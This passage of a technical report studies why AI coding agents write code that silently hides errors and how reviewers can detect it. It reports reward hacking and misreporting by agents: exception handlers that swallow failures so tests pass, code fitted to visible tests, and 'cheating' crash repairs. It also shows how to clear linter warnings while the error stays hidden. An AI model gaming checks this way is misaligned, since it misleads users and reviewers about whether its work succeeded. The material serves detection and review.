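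Parris's main comparison found more exception-handling failures in AI files than in human ones, as his hypothesis predicts. But rewarding models for passing tests would also be expected to produce this excess, and his description of the hypothesis includes code that satisfies "a shallow success criterion", which could just as well be an automatic test. His studies didn't measure how raters react to crashes, and the earlier safety research he cites is mainly about evasive answers in conversation. He also accepts that his data don't support the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which AI code would do worse on every check.

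Models could also learn to suppress errors by imitating human code, without any reward. In Parris's comparison, the human files had about 70 per cent as many exception-handling failures as the AI files, so a model that copied human habits exactly would produce most of the AI total. Imitation alone doesn't easily explain the rest, unless models learn more from code with unusually many handlers. Tutorials might be one source of such code, since catching an error and printing a message keeps a short example running. Models also imitate other models. Liu and colleagues trained their model on about 8,000 sequences of attempts by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, and it could have picked up any habits in those attempts.

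A prompt might lead a model to write broad exception handlers even if it rarely does so otherwise. If a user asks for "robust" code or tells an agent that the program must never crash, a broad handler is an easy way to comply. But this explanation doesn't fit the kernel fallback well, because the published Kevin prompt is a request for speed and doesn't mention robustness or error handling.

The four explanations make different predictions:

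| Explanation | When suppression should increase | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | During training on existing code or example answers | The amount of suppression in those examples |
| Human ratings | During training on ratings | Whether raters check results and read the handlers |
| Test-based reward | During reinforcement learning on tests, especially hard tasks with weak suites | Adding tests that reject the default or require an exception |
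| Prompts | Only when the prompt asks for robustness | The wording, with the model unchanged |

To separate them, researchers could save a model before and after each training stage and give every version the same tasks and prompts. They would have to make operations fail and record how often each version's code hides the failure, as well as count handlers, because later versions may write longer programs or do more work that can fail. The earliest version may not follow instructions well, so researchers might have to give it half-written files to complete. Repeating the comparison with and without a request for robust code would measure the effect of the prompt.

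Parris proposes future work comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with one that has also trained on human feedback. If the second model had also trained on test results, it would be unclear which kind of reward caused any difference between the two. A cleaner experiment on test-based reward would start two training runs from the same saved model and add tests of how the code handles failures to only one. If suppression grew only in the run without those tests, the reward would be the likely cause.

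More than one explanation may be right. A model could learn from human code to write a few broad exception handlers, write more of them when a prompt asks for robustness, and then get higher rewards for the attempts that contain them.

Training records could also show whether attempts that suppress errors pass more often than others. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, reports how often seven other suspicious behaviours occurred and how often those attempts passed. The more common behaviours did not always have higher pass rates. Fitting code to the visible tests occurred in 30 per cent of attempts, but only 51.6 per cent of those passed, compared with 60.0 per cent of all attempts. Retrieving an existing solution occurred in 4.3 per cent of attempts, and 72.3 per cent of those passed.

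These figures combine easy and hard tasks. A model may use shortcuts mainly when it is stuck, which would make the shortcuts look less successful than they are. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a study of suppression would have to compare, within each task, the rewards of attempts that hide errors with those of attempts that don't.

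## Finding suppression by reading code: linters and AI judges

A reviewer can look for suppressed errors without running the code. A linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules, finds exception handlers that match suspicious patterns. A language model can also take the code's purpose into account, but its verdicts are less predictable.

### What the Python rules match

Linters mostly look for bare, broad and empty handlers.

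Ruff, a Python linter from the company Astral, has separate rules for bare, broad and empty exception handlers. Ruff's *bare-except (E722)* (2023) covers bare handlers, Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* covers broad ones, and Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* covers empty ones. BLE001 doesn't flag a bare `except:`, so finding both bare and broad handlers requires E722 as well. The documentation for BLE001 once said that it did flag them, which Kitaev corrected in *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*.

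Pylint also has separate rules for bare and broad handlers. Klocwork's *Broad except*, adapted from Pylint's guide, describes the rule for broad handlers. Pylint originally numbered this rule W0703 and now numbers it W0718.

| Rule | What it matches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ruff E722, Pylint W0702 | `except:` with no type | `except Exception:` |
| Ruff BLE001 | `except Exception:` and `except BaseException:` | Bare handlers, and broad ones that re-raise the exception or log its traceback |
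| Pylint W0703 | Handlers for types that are too general | Handlers for specific types, whatever they return |
| Ruff S110 | Handlers that contain only `pass` | Handlers that return a default value |

Tools differ on whether to flag empty handlers that catch only a specific exception. Xygeni's *Empty Except Block* describes a commercial rule that flags `except ValueError: pass` as well as the bare version. The security checker Bandit has a similar rule, and OpenStack's *B110* explains how to make it ignore empty handlers that name a specific type. Either choice is defensible, because ignoring a `FileNotFoundError` is harmless when the code is deleting a temporary file but harmful when it is loading customer records.

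Aspirator, a Java checker by Yuan and colleagues, detects more kinds of error suppression than any of these rules, because it also flags exception handlers that are unfinished or only write to a log.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has entries matching these rules. CWE-1069 covers empty exception blocks, CWE-396 covers catching a generic exception, and CWE-390 covers detecting an error and taking no action. A function that reports success after a failure fits CWE-393, returning a wrong status code. Reviewers can use the entries as standard names for problems they have found, but most entries are too general to use as search patterns.

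A clean linter report also depends on which rules were switched on. Until July 2026, Ruff's default rules included the one for bare handlers but not BLE001. Astral then released version 0.16.0, which raised the number of default rules from 59 to 413 and included BLE001. Willison (2026) writes in *Ruff v0.16.0* that he found BLE001 among the new defaults when the automatic checks on his own projects began to fail. A project that uses an older version or selects its own rules can still pass Ruff with broad handlers throughout its code.

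### Three handlers checked by hand

These three functions show how the rules work in practice:

```python
# A: empty broad handler
def finish_order(order):
    try:
        send_receipt(order)
    except Exception:
        pass

# B: narrow handler with a wrong default
def stock_level(product):
    try:
        return warehouse.count(product)
    except ConnectionError:
        return 0

# C: outermost handler of a job runner
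def run_all(jobs):
    for job in jobs:
        try:
            job.run()
        except Exception as err:
            job.mark_failed(err)
```

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare handler (E722, W0702) | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Broad handler (BLE001, W0703) | Warning | No warning | Warning |
| Empty handler (S110) | Warning | No warning | No warning |

The rules for broad and empty handlers both flag function A. If the receipt fails to send, neither the customer nor the shop finds out.

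Function B gets no warnings, although it is the most misleading of the three. When the connection to the warehouse drops, it reports that every product is out of stock. Its handler names one exception and does something with it, so it satisfies every rule in the table. To find the fault, a linter would have to interpret 0 as "none left".

The warning on Function C is a false alarm. The function catches every exception, but it marks each failed job as failed in the job's status, where anyone can see it, and moves on to the next. It therefore meets the criteria for sound defensive code.

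One handler in Willison's results is harder to classify. It is in a test file, in a helper that runs a database query and returns `True` if the query works and `False` if it raises any exception. The helper seems to check whether the installed database supports a feature, in which case `False` is correct when the feature is missing. But the handler would also return `False` if somebody misspelt the query, so the warning is worth checking even if the code turns out to be fine.

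### Satisfying a rule while the error stays hidden

Removing a warning can take less work than fixing the handler. For function A, one extra line is enough:

```python
    except Exception:
        logging.debug("receipt not sent", exc_info=True)
```

S110 no longer applies because the handler does something. Neither does BLE001, because it exempts handlers that log the exception with its traceback, which `exc_info=True` adds. The exemption used to cover only the more serious logging levels. Ruff's *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* extended it to the rest, including `debug`, and version 0.16.0 made that change standard. Python doesn't show debug messages by default, so in many programs this handler would be as silent as the original.

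Astral made the exemption because logging is a common way to pass on exception traces. This makes sense if the aim is to help programmers diagnose failures later, but logging doesn't change the test results. The example in the S110 documentation replaces `pass` with a call to `logging.exception`. This leaves a better record, but tests that only check that no exception is raised would still pass.

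Another Ruff rule can move a suppressed error out of the other rules' reach. Astral's *suppressible-exception (SIM105)* recommends replacing an empty handler with `contextlib.suppress`. Applied to function A, it would give:

```python
    with contextlib.suppress(Exception):
        send_receipt(order)
```

This code still hides every error, but it has no `except` clause, so it no longer matches the pattern documented for BLE001 or S110.

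Changing the exception type can be equally cosmetic. Pylint recommends `except Exception:` to programmers who want to catch every program error without catching Control-C. Sourcery's *Do Not Use Bare Except* makes the same replacement and leaves the rest of the handler alone. The change fixes the Control-C problem, but a handler that returned 0.0 for a misspelt column name will still return it. Listing `KeyError`, `TypeError`, `ValueError` and `OSError` instead would also avoid the rules for broad handlers, while still catching most of the errors that a small data-processing function is likely to raise.

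Programmers can also tell the linter to ignore a line or a whole file. Ruff 0.16.0 can add these ignore comments automatically. A comment can include a reason, which gives a reviewer something to check. For example, "reports failure through job status" would be a useful reason beside function C.

These shortcuts matter when a coding agent works through a list of linter warnings. Ruff's BLE001 warning identifies the line and advises against catching `Exception`, but it doesn't list the exceptions that the code inside the `try` block can raise. Tao and colleagues found that this information helped a model most when it wrote handlers. Without it, an agent can guess at a type, add a logging call or add an ignore comment, and any of these would clear the warning. Willison, who used agents to upgrade his three projects, wrote that Ruff's output gave an agent everything it needed to fix the problems,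 which seems too optimistic for BLE001.

### What TRACE measured

A language model can in principle detect problems that a linter can't, such as code that reports a false stock level of 0 when the warehouse is unreachable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces the most relevant test of this ability so far, the TRACE benchmark, which measures how well models recognise reward hacking in the work of coding agents.

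TRACE contains 517 trajectories, which are conversations between a user and a coding agent, including the commands the agent ran, and average about 26 messages each. In 268 of them the agent commits at least one of 54 types of hack, and the other 249 are benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, so the hacks did not happen in real training or work. It was told to make them subtle and realistic, and three software engineers then checked the trajectories and accepted about 81 per cent.

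The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in two settings. In the isolated setting, the model judged a single trajectory. In the contrastive setting, it judged groups of five or ten trajectories, some hacked and some benign. GPT-5.2 did best in both, with a detection rate of 45 per cent in the isolated setting and 63 per cent in the contrastive one.

"Detection rate" sounds like the share of hacks the model found, but it is an F1 score. For hacks, the formula is

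F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, the precision, is the share of flagged trajectories that really contain a hack, and R, the recall, is the share of hacked trajectories that the model flags. The researchers report a "macro" score, which normally means the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, hacked and benign.

On TRACE's mix of trajectories, flipping a coin would score about 50 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.2 scored in isolation. A judge can score this low and still give warnings well worth reading. One that never raises a false alarm but finds only three hacks in ten has an F1 score of 46 per cent for hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this in isolation. Everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most of them. Because such a judge misses so many hacks, the lack of a warning is almost no help in deciding whether to trust a test result.

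All the models did better when they could compare trajectories. Most of the improvement came from going from one trajectory to five, and going to ten added little. The models also did better when more of the group was benign. A reviewer could therefore give a judge several attempts at the same task. But TRACE gives each trajectory its own scenario, so its groups seem to combine unrelated tasks, and the gain from comparing attempts at one task could be larger or smaller.

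### Where exception suppression fits in TRACE

One of TRACE's 54 types is "Exception Suppression", which it defines as wrapping *test* code in `try` and `except` blocks to ignore failures. This covers a handler around an assertion, but not one that returns 0.0 in the program itself. None of the other types exactly matches that kind of silent fallback, though one covers leaving out error handling that no test checks, and another covers catching system signals to keep a failure from spreading.

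Deshpande and colleagues give results for broad categories but not for individual types, so their paper gives only an indirect indication of how often the models noticed exception suppression. They distinguish syntactic hacks, which interfere with the mechanics of evaluation, from semantic ones, which meet the letter of a requirement but defeat its purpose. Their score for how well the models identified the kind of hack ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic categories such as test modification, which includes exception suppression, and from 0 to about 0.4 for semantic categories.

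A handler around an assertion should therefore be among the easier hacks to recognise. When the researchers read a sample of the models' reasoning, they found that successful detections usually quoted specific code, such as `try` blocks that silently pass. A fallback inside the program is probably harder to recognise, because that requires understanding the function's purpose. This is an inference from the categories, and a test of silent fallbacks could contradict it.

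When models missed hacks, they often called the trajectory benign because the user in it had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also tended to treat poor implementations as ordinary engineering weaknesses. A judge could therefore miss a silent fallback if the agent announces that it has added "graceful error handling", the user thanks it, and any remaining fault looks like a matter of code quality.

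### Newer results from RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets related to reward hacking, including TRACE. Its main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. Six inexpensive models each read one transcript at a time and estimated the probability that it contained a hack.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962, and its verdicts were right 93 per cent of the time. These results don't show an improvement on TRACE's 63 per cent, because the models, the measure and most of the transcripts were different.

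The judges did worse on the material closest to everyday agent work. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, a dataset of longer agent runs from the evaluation organisation METR, than on the other datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96 to 80 per cent. TRACE and MALT differ from the other datasets in several ways, including length, tool use and types of hack, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop.

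Even so, these results make the 45 per cent from TRACE look less like a fixed limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right on 82.5 per cent of the TRACE and MALT transcripts combined. Even if all its mistakes were on TRACE, it was right on at least 68 per cent of those transcripts, which implies an F1 score for hacks of at least 55 per cent. A cheap model thus seems to have done better than GPT-5.2 when both judged single trajectories.

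The prompts may explain part of the difference. In the only detection prompt they print, Deshpande and colleagues ask the model to compare several trajectories and pick out the outliers. If they used it unchanged in the isolated setting, the model had no other trajectories to compare. Quan and colleagues instead asked how likely the user was to want the transcript flagged. A team that uses an AI judge should therefore test its own prompt on examples with known answers.

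The choice of model matters at least as much. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35 per cent of clean transcripts, while Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent. Additional training didn't reliably help. When Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the other five datasets and tested it on TRACE, its AUROC rose only from 0.716 to 0.742, and its accuracy stayed below 60 per cent.

They also tried having a model pick out suspicious excerpts and judging only those. Qwen Flash scored 0.977 on a set of 800 full transcripts and 0.958 on its own excerpts. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts, the score fell to 0.879. This is a reason to be cautious about sending a judge only the handlers that a linter has flagged. The linter would never flag function B, so the judge wouldn't receive it.

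RH-Detect has no separate result for exception suppression. It merges TRACE's 54 types into broader groups, so it counts an exception handler around an assertion in the same group as deleted tests and weakened assertions.

### A scanner and a language model on the same files

To test an AI judge on suppression inside programs, Parris gave the language model MiniMax M2 the same checklist as his AIRA scanner and ran both on code from the largest of his company systems. He reports that the model produced findings "at a 44:1 ratio below" the scanner, which sounds as if it missed nearly all the suppressed errors.

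| Code examined | Model findings | Scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository (1,124 files) | 0 | 3,297 |
| `engine/runtime` folder (28 files) | 5 | 222 |
| `api` folder (58 files) | 6 | 250 |
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 6 | 34 |
| `deliberation.py` | 0 | 26 |
| `startup.py` | 0 | 29 |

Parris doesn't explain how he calculated the ratio, but it matches only the `engine/runtime` folder, where the scanner had 222 findings and the model had 5, or 44 to 1. The whole repository didn't fit in the prompt, so the model's zero findings there mean very little. Parris states that only the three single-file prompts were complete. In those files, the scanner had 89 findings and the model had 6, or about 15 to 1.

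Even this ratio is misleading because the two methods seem to count differently. The scanner can report the same problem many times in one file. In `deliberation.py`, its 26 findings came from seven failed checks. The model had to return a verdict for each check, so it had fewer chances to repeat a finding.

Comparing the verdicts is fairer. The scanner recorded 22 failed checks across the three files, and the model marked 17 of them as passed, including those for broad exception suppression and scattered fallbacks. The five failures it agreed with were all in `critic_infrastructure.py`, where the scanner had recorded seven.

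The data are too thin to support Parris's conclusion that the tendency to hide failure affects AI judges as well as AI-written code. They cover one model and three files from one hand-picked system, and he reports no human review of the 17 disagreements. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, like the warning about function C, and the model may have been right to pass them. It may equally have overlooked real faults. Someone who knew the system would have to read the disputed code to find out.

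The result partly agrees with TRACE, where Claude Opus 4.5 also missed most problems when it judged trajectories one at a time. But GPT-5 Nano made the opposite mistake, so not all AI judges are lenient.

### A reading order for reviewers

A reviewer can start with the linter, because it takes seconds and finds the crudest cases. This command runs the three Ruff rules even if the project's own settings leave them out:

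```bash
ruff check --select E722,BLE001,S110 .
```

Running the linter before and after the change keeps old warnings from obscuring new ones. The reviewer should also search the change for `contextlib.suppress`, new ignore comments and edits to the linter's settings, because any of these can remove a warning without changing what happens to the error.

After that, the reviewer should read every handler that the change adds or edits, including those with no warnings. Narrow handlers that return a value need the most attention because the linter rules don't flag them. The reviewer should also look for needless defaults, such as `row.get("price", 0)`. An AI judge can help if it receives the whole change and the task description. Its objections are worth following up, but the reviewer should still read every handler even if it approves the change.

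The last step is to find the functions that call the changed code and see what they do with the fallback value. For `stock_level`, one caller might display "sold out" on a product page, which loses a few sales while the warehouse connection is down. Another might order new stock whenever the level reaches 0, so a dropped connection would make the shop reorder everything it sells.

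## Exposing suppression by making the code fail

Running the code can settle many of the doubts that remain after reading it. The six procedures below are ordered from least to most effort. Each starts from the CSV function with the misspelt column name and the broad handler that returns 0.0 on any error. That version passes tests 1, 2 and 3 and fails tests 4 and 5.

### 1. Record every exception the program catches

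A swallowed exception leaves no trace in the test results, but Python can report it. The Python documentation's *sys.monitoring* page lists an event called `EXCEPTION_HANDLED`, which occurs whenever a program handles an exception. These lines, placed at the top of the test file, print each one:

```python
import sys

mon = sys.monitoring
mon.use_tool_id(mon.DEBUGGER_ID, "caught exceptions")

def report(code, offset, exc):
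    if code.co_filename.endswith("prices.py"):
        print(code.co_name, repr(exc))

mon.register_callback(mon.DEBUGGER_ID, mon.events.EXCEPTION_HANDLED, report)
mon.set_events(mon.DEBUGGER_ID, mon.events.EXCEPTION_HANDLED)
```

For the CSV function, the output shows `KeyError('Price')` during tests 1, 2 and 4, and a `FileNotFoundError` during test 5. The file-name check filters out exceptions that Python's own libraries catch in normal operation. Python counts the clean-up at the end of a `with` block as handling an exception, so one exception can appear several times, and an entry doesn't prove that the exception stopped there.

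A `KeyError` or `NameError` in this list suggests a bug, while a timeout may be expected. Caught exceptions are common even in healthy test runs. Cornu, Seinturier and Monperrus (2013), in *Reasoning and Improving on Software Resilience against Unanticipated Exceptions*, logged exceptions in nine well-tested Java projects. In each project, between 4 and 26 per cent of the tests made the program throw and catch an exception internally and still passed.

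The log misses handlers that no test triggers. It also misses needless defaults, because `row.get("Price", 0)` never raises anything.

### 2. Remove or narrow the handler

The quickest way to disable a handler is to replace its `return 0.0` with `raise`, which passes the exception on. Tests 1, 2 and 4 now fail with `KeyError: 'Price'`, and test 5 passes. The score drops from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5, but you can now identify the bug from the failures.

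Narrowing the handler to `except FileNotFoundError` exposes the `KeyError` too. Test 5 still fails, because the narrow handler continues to hide the missing file.

A sound handler can also fail this check. Suppose a test leaves out the optional page-size setting and expects the documented default of 20. Without its handler, `page_size` raises a `KeyError`, the same exception type as in the CSV function, and the test fails. A test that expects the web server to return status 500 for a broken request also fails without the server's handler, because the exception escapes.

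Such a failure shows only that the test needs the handler, not whether it should. The page-size test deliberately creates the situation the handler exists for, whereas tests 1 and 2 use an ordinary file that should cause no error. A test on valid input that passes only because of a handler is therefore suspect. This check also exposes the GPU-kernel fallback, even though that fallback returns correct answers, because the broken kernel's exception is no longer caught.

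Removing an exception handler has no effect on the test results if the tests never trigger the handler. It also doesn't reveal errors that code suppresses without a handler.

### 3. Turn warnings into errors

The `-W error` option does this for the whole run:

```bash
python -W error -m unittest
```

`average_price` produces no warnings, so the option doesn't change its results. The option does expose `safe_average`, because Python 3.14 warns about the `return` in its `finally` block, and with the option on, that warning stops the file from compiling. The warning doesn't appear if Python loads a previously compiled copy.

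A broad handler can swallow these new exceptions too. If somebody corrected the column name and added a warning about incomplete rows inside the `try` block, `-W error` would turn the warning into an exception, the handler would return 0.0, and tests 1 to 3 would still pass. It is therefore better to run this check with the handler disabled, or alongside the log of caught exceptions.

A warning filter inside the program can also override the option. Conversely, a harmless warning from an outside library about an outdated feature can make the whole run fail, so a failure is only a reason to read the warning.

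### How much error handling the tests reach

The first three procedures reuse the existing tests, so they reveal little about code those tests never run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. The pull requests came from AIDev, the dataset that also supplied Parris's AI files. Measuring coverage (which lines the tests run) required a working copy of each project, so the coverage figures come from 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones.

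Error handling was a weak spot in both languages:

| Kind of line the agents added | Java lines no test ran | Python lines no test ran |
|---|---|---|
| `try` and `catch` or `except` | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |
| `throw` or `raise` | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |
| `if` | 13.3% of 308 | 62.5% of 3,094 |
| Assignment | 16.1% of 671 | 63.1% of 9,472 |

In Java the contrast with ordinary code is large, but the sample is only 43 lines. The Python sample is much bigger and the contrast smaller, because the tests missed most lines of nearly every kind. Dipongkor and colleagues sorted each line by the innermost syntax around it, so an assignment inside a handler probably counts as an assignment. They also had no human pull requests for comparison, so the study doesn't show that agents test error handling less than people do.

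The agents' own tests filled few of these gaps. About half of the pull requests that changed program code included no test changes. When pull requests did include test changes, the agent's tests increased coverage of its new lines in 35.9 per cent of those in Java and 22.5 per cent of those in Python. Tests can also cover a line without detecting a fault in it, as tests 1 and 2 do when they run the CSV function's handler.

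### 4. Add value tests and failure-path tests

Tests 4 and 5 already expose the CSV function's handler. Three more tests cover forms of suppression that could get past these two:

```python
def test_6_other_prices(self):
    self.assertEqual(average_price("other.csv"), 4.0)

def test_7_bad_price(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValueError):
        average_price("bad_price.csv")

def test_8_random_prices(self):
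    for _ in range(100):
        prices = [random.randint(1, 1000) for _ in range(10)]
        write_prices("random.csv", prices)
        self.assertAlmostEqual(average_price("random.csv"), sum(prices) / 10)
```

Test 6 is needed because the invented rows in the earlier fallback happened to average 12.5. Test 7 uses a file with one price of "n/a" to catch the loop that silently drops unreadable rows. Test 8 checks a hundred different averages, so no fixed default can match them all, and it uses a small helper, `write_prices`, to write the file.

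The exception type in test 7 matters because `assertRaises(Exception)` would also accept a `KeyError`. If someone removed the handler but left the column name wrong, the test would pass as though the code had correctly reported a bad price.

These tests give the clearest results of the six procedures, but they cover only what somebody thought to specify. If the owner of the data wants unreadable rows skipped and counted, test 7 is wrong. An agent that wrote the fallback may also write a test for it, such as one that requires `average_price("missing.csv")` to equal 0.0. That looks like a test of error handling, but the code has to suppress the error to pass it. Someone who knows what the program is for has to decide the expected results.

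In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that everyone he has talked to who cares about testing thinks the tests models write by default are poor. He favours randomized tests and finds that a model-written generator of random inputs turns up real bugs within minutes in most projects, although it also misses basic cases. These findings come from one engineer's experience rather than a measurement. Random inputs alone wouldn't expose the CSV handler, because the function never crashes. Test 8 exposes it because it also calculates the right answer.

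### 5. Inject faults and see whether the caller finds out

Fault injection means making a call or component fail on purpose. Python's `patch` can replace `open` with a version that always raises an exception:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_9_unreadable_file(self):
    with patch("builtins.open", side_effect=PermissionError("injected")):
        with self.assertRaises(PermissionError):
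            average_price("known.csv")
```

The CSV function returns 0.0 and fails this test. The version without a handler passes it, even with the wrong column name, because opening the file fails before the lookup happens.

The same method works for a network call that times out or a database that refuses a connection. The test then has to check that the caller receives some sign of the failure, such as a status other than "ok" from `save_order`.

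The timing of a fault also affects what a test can detect. *TripleAgent* (2018), a study of fault injection in Java, distinguishes between injecting an exception only the first time the program reaches a given point and injecting it every time. A function that retries a download needs both tests, because it should return real data after a single timeout but raise an exception if every attempt times out. The position of the fault matters too. The version of `average_price` that drops unreadable rows opens its file outside the `try` block, so it passes test 9, and only a fault inside the loop exposes the suppression.

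This effort can be worthwhile, because many of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied would have shown up in any test that ran the faulty handler.

### What exception injection found in Java projects

Cornu and colleagues automated the idea with a method they call short-circuit testing. Their tool inserts an exception at the start of a `try` block, choosing a type that the handler catches, so none of the block's normal code runs. The tool then reruns every test that uses the block, and repeats this for each handler in the program.

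They applied it to 241 pairs of `try` and `catch` blocks in the nine Java projects and asked two things about each. One was whether the program still passed its tests when the whole `try` block failed. It did for nine pairs, which the researchers call "purely resilient", meaning the handler is as good as the code it replaces. Another 38 were undecided. For the remaining 194 pairs, about 80 per cent, at least one test failed because the block's work had not been done. These projects had unusually thorough tests, so the share would probably be lower in other code.

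They also tested whether a handler works the same way wherever in the block the exception occurs. For 92 pairs, the tests that already used the handler still passed when the exception came at the beginning. For 24, at least one such test failed, often because the handler relied on something that would have been set by a line that the exception skipped. The tests gave too little information to judge the other 125.

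A test that still passes after an exception is injected can mean that the code is resilient or that the test is weak. The researchers treat the tests as the specification, so they read a pass as resilience. If the CSV function had its column name corrected but kept its broad handler, and only tests 1 to 3 were run, an injected exception would make it return 0.0 and all three tests would pass. The method would classify this handler as purely resilient, the same label it gives a perfect fallback, but adding test 4 would reverse that classification.

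The researchers then propose broadening handlers to catch more exception types wherever the tests still pass, which they found they could do for 84 of the 92 pairs. This might make a well-tested program more robust, but in a program with weak tests it would produce the kind of handlers that a reviewer would want to narrow.

### 6. Change the code and see whether any test notices

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as turning `==` into `!=`, and runs the tests on the changed version, which is called a mutant. As *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) explains, the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is

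killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one whose change makes no difference to the program's behaviour, so no test could kill it.

A broad handler lowers this score. The table below shows three mutants of the CSV function with the correct column name, using only tests 1 to 3:

| Change | Without a handler | With the broad handler |
|---|---|---|
| `"price"` becomes `"Xprice"` | Killed by tests 1 and 2 | Survives |
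| `if not prices` becomes `if prices` | Killed by test 3 | Survives |
| `/` becomes `*` | Survives | Survives |

The first change recreates the original bug. The second makes the function divide by zero for an empty file, and the handler turns that error into the 0.0 that test 3 expects. The tests kill two of the three mutants without the handler and none with it. Test 4 kills all three in both versions, so the suite needs it.

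Automatic tools that write tests to kill mutants can discard tests that expose a bug already in the program. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used mutmut, a mutation tool for Python, and accepted a new test only if it passed twice on the unchanged program. This rule is a sensible way to remove tests that expect the wrong answer, but it assumes that the program is correct. If the program already contained the misspelt column name, the rule would throw out test 4.

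A cruder version, which takes less computation, deletes the body of a function. Researchers call a function pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails when its body is gone. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) looked for such functions in 21 open-source Java projects. Their tool removes the body and, if the function must return a value, tries fixed values such as 0.0 and 0.1 in turn.

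They found that 2,540 of 28,808 functions (9 per cent) were pseudo-tested, with some even in well-tested projects. The share ranged from 1 to 46 per cent across projects, compared with 6 to 53 per cent in an earlier study by Niedermayr and colleagues.

This check is close to a direct test for silent fallbacks. A function whose handler always fires behaves as if its body were `return 0.0`, so if that line passes the tests, they can't detect such a handler. The strict definition can miss this because the researchers' tool lists a function as pseudo-tested only if every substitute passes. With tests 1 to 3, `return 0.0` passes everything but `return 0.1` fails the test for an empty file, so the tool wouldn't list `average_price`. A reviewer should therefore try the function's own fallback value and look at that result separately.

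Deleting a function's whole body can also reveal weak tests despite a good mutation score. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, the tests killed all 69 mutants of one function because each mutant crashed the program. Yet no test failed when the researchers deleted the function's body. A broad exception handler around that function could have stopped those crashes from reaching the tests.

One faulty test in the study used a `try` block with an empty handler around an operation that should have thrown an exception, so the test passed whether or not the exception occurred. Vera-Pérez and colleagues added a call to `fail()` directly after the operation, and the project accepted the change. This works in Java because `catch (Exception)` doesn't catch the error that `fail()` throws. In Python, `except Exception` would catch the error from `fail()`, so the test should use `assertRaises` instead.

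Another test compared two copies of a program's output. When the researchers emptied the function that wrote the data, both copies were blank and the test still passed.

Developers from three of the projects looked at 101 pseudo-tested functions and considered only 30 worth more testing. Both forms of this procedure need many test runs. They show which mistakes the tests would miss, but they don't show whether the program is correct.

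### When the only check is that the crash has gone

Research on repairing security bugs shows that checking only for crashes can miss many bad repairs. Meta (2025) built AutoPatchBench from 136 bugs found by fuzzing C and C++ programs, each with a verified human fix. A repair first has to compile and stop the original crash. The benchmark then fuzzes the repaired program for ten minutes and checks whether its variables and return values match those of the correctly fixed program on the same inputs.

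Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler bugs. The models produced a repair that stopped the crash for about 60 per cent of the bugs, but only 5 to 11 per cent of the bugs had a repair that also survived the fuzzing and the comparison. The detailed figures for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, were:

| Stage | Repairs remaining |
|---|---|
| Compiled and stopped the crash | 73 |
| Passed ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
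| Matched the correct program's behaviour | 12 |
| Accepted by security experts | 5 |

The experts examined all 44 repairs that had passed the fuzzing. They rejected seven that the comparison had accepted and accepted none that it had rejected. But only five repairs were good, which is too few to show that the comparison never rejects a good one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatchBench* that it might, because two programs can produce the same results through different intermediate values.

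Meta's models are now old and its repair tool could change only one function at a time, but newer agents still often stop a crash without fully fixing the bug. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2 per cent of the tasks, but only 59.2 per cent of its repairs passed all the checks, which covered related crashing inputs, harmless inputs and the projects' own tests. The researchers chose bugs whose real cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Superficial repairs are more likely for such bugs, so the gap between the two figures may be smaller for ordinary bugs.

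One of their examples, from an older benchmark, closely resembles a silent fallback. The compiler of mruby, a version of the Ruby language, sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments together, and the program crashed later when it tried to unpack them. The agent added a type check where the crash occurred instead of fixing the compiler. That stopped the reported crash, but if the first argument had the expected type, the program continued with the wrong arguments.

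Some rejected repairs may be genuine but incomplete fixes rather than suppressed errors. Meta reports that "cheating", where a model changed or removed code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause, occurred in some instances and was more common when the model retried within the same attempt. It doesn't say how many of the rejected repairs were of this kind.

A repair can also be rejected for raising an unnecessary error. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible repair raises an error unless both arguments are text. It stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

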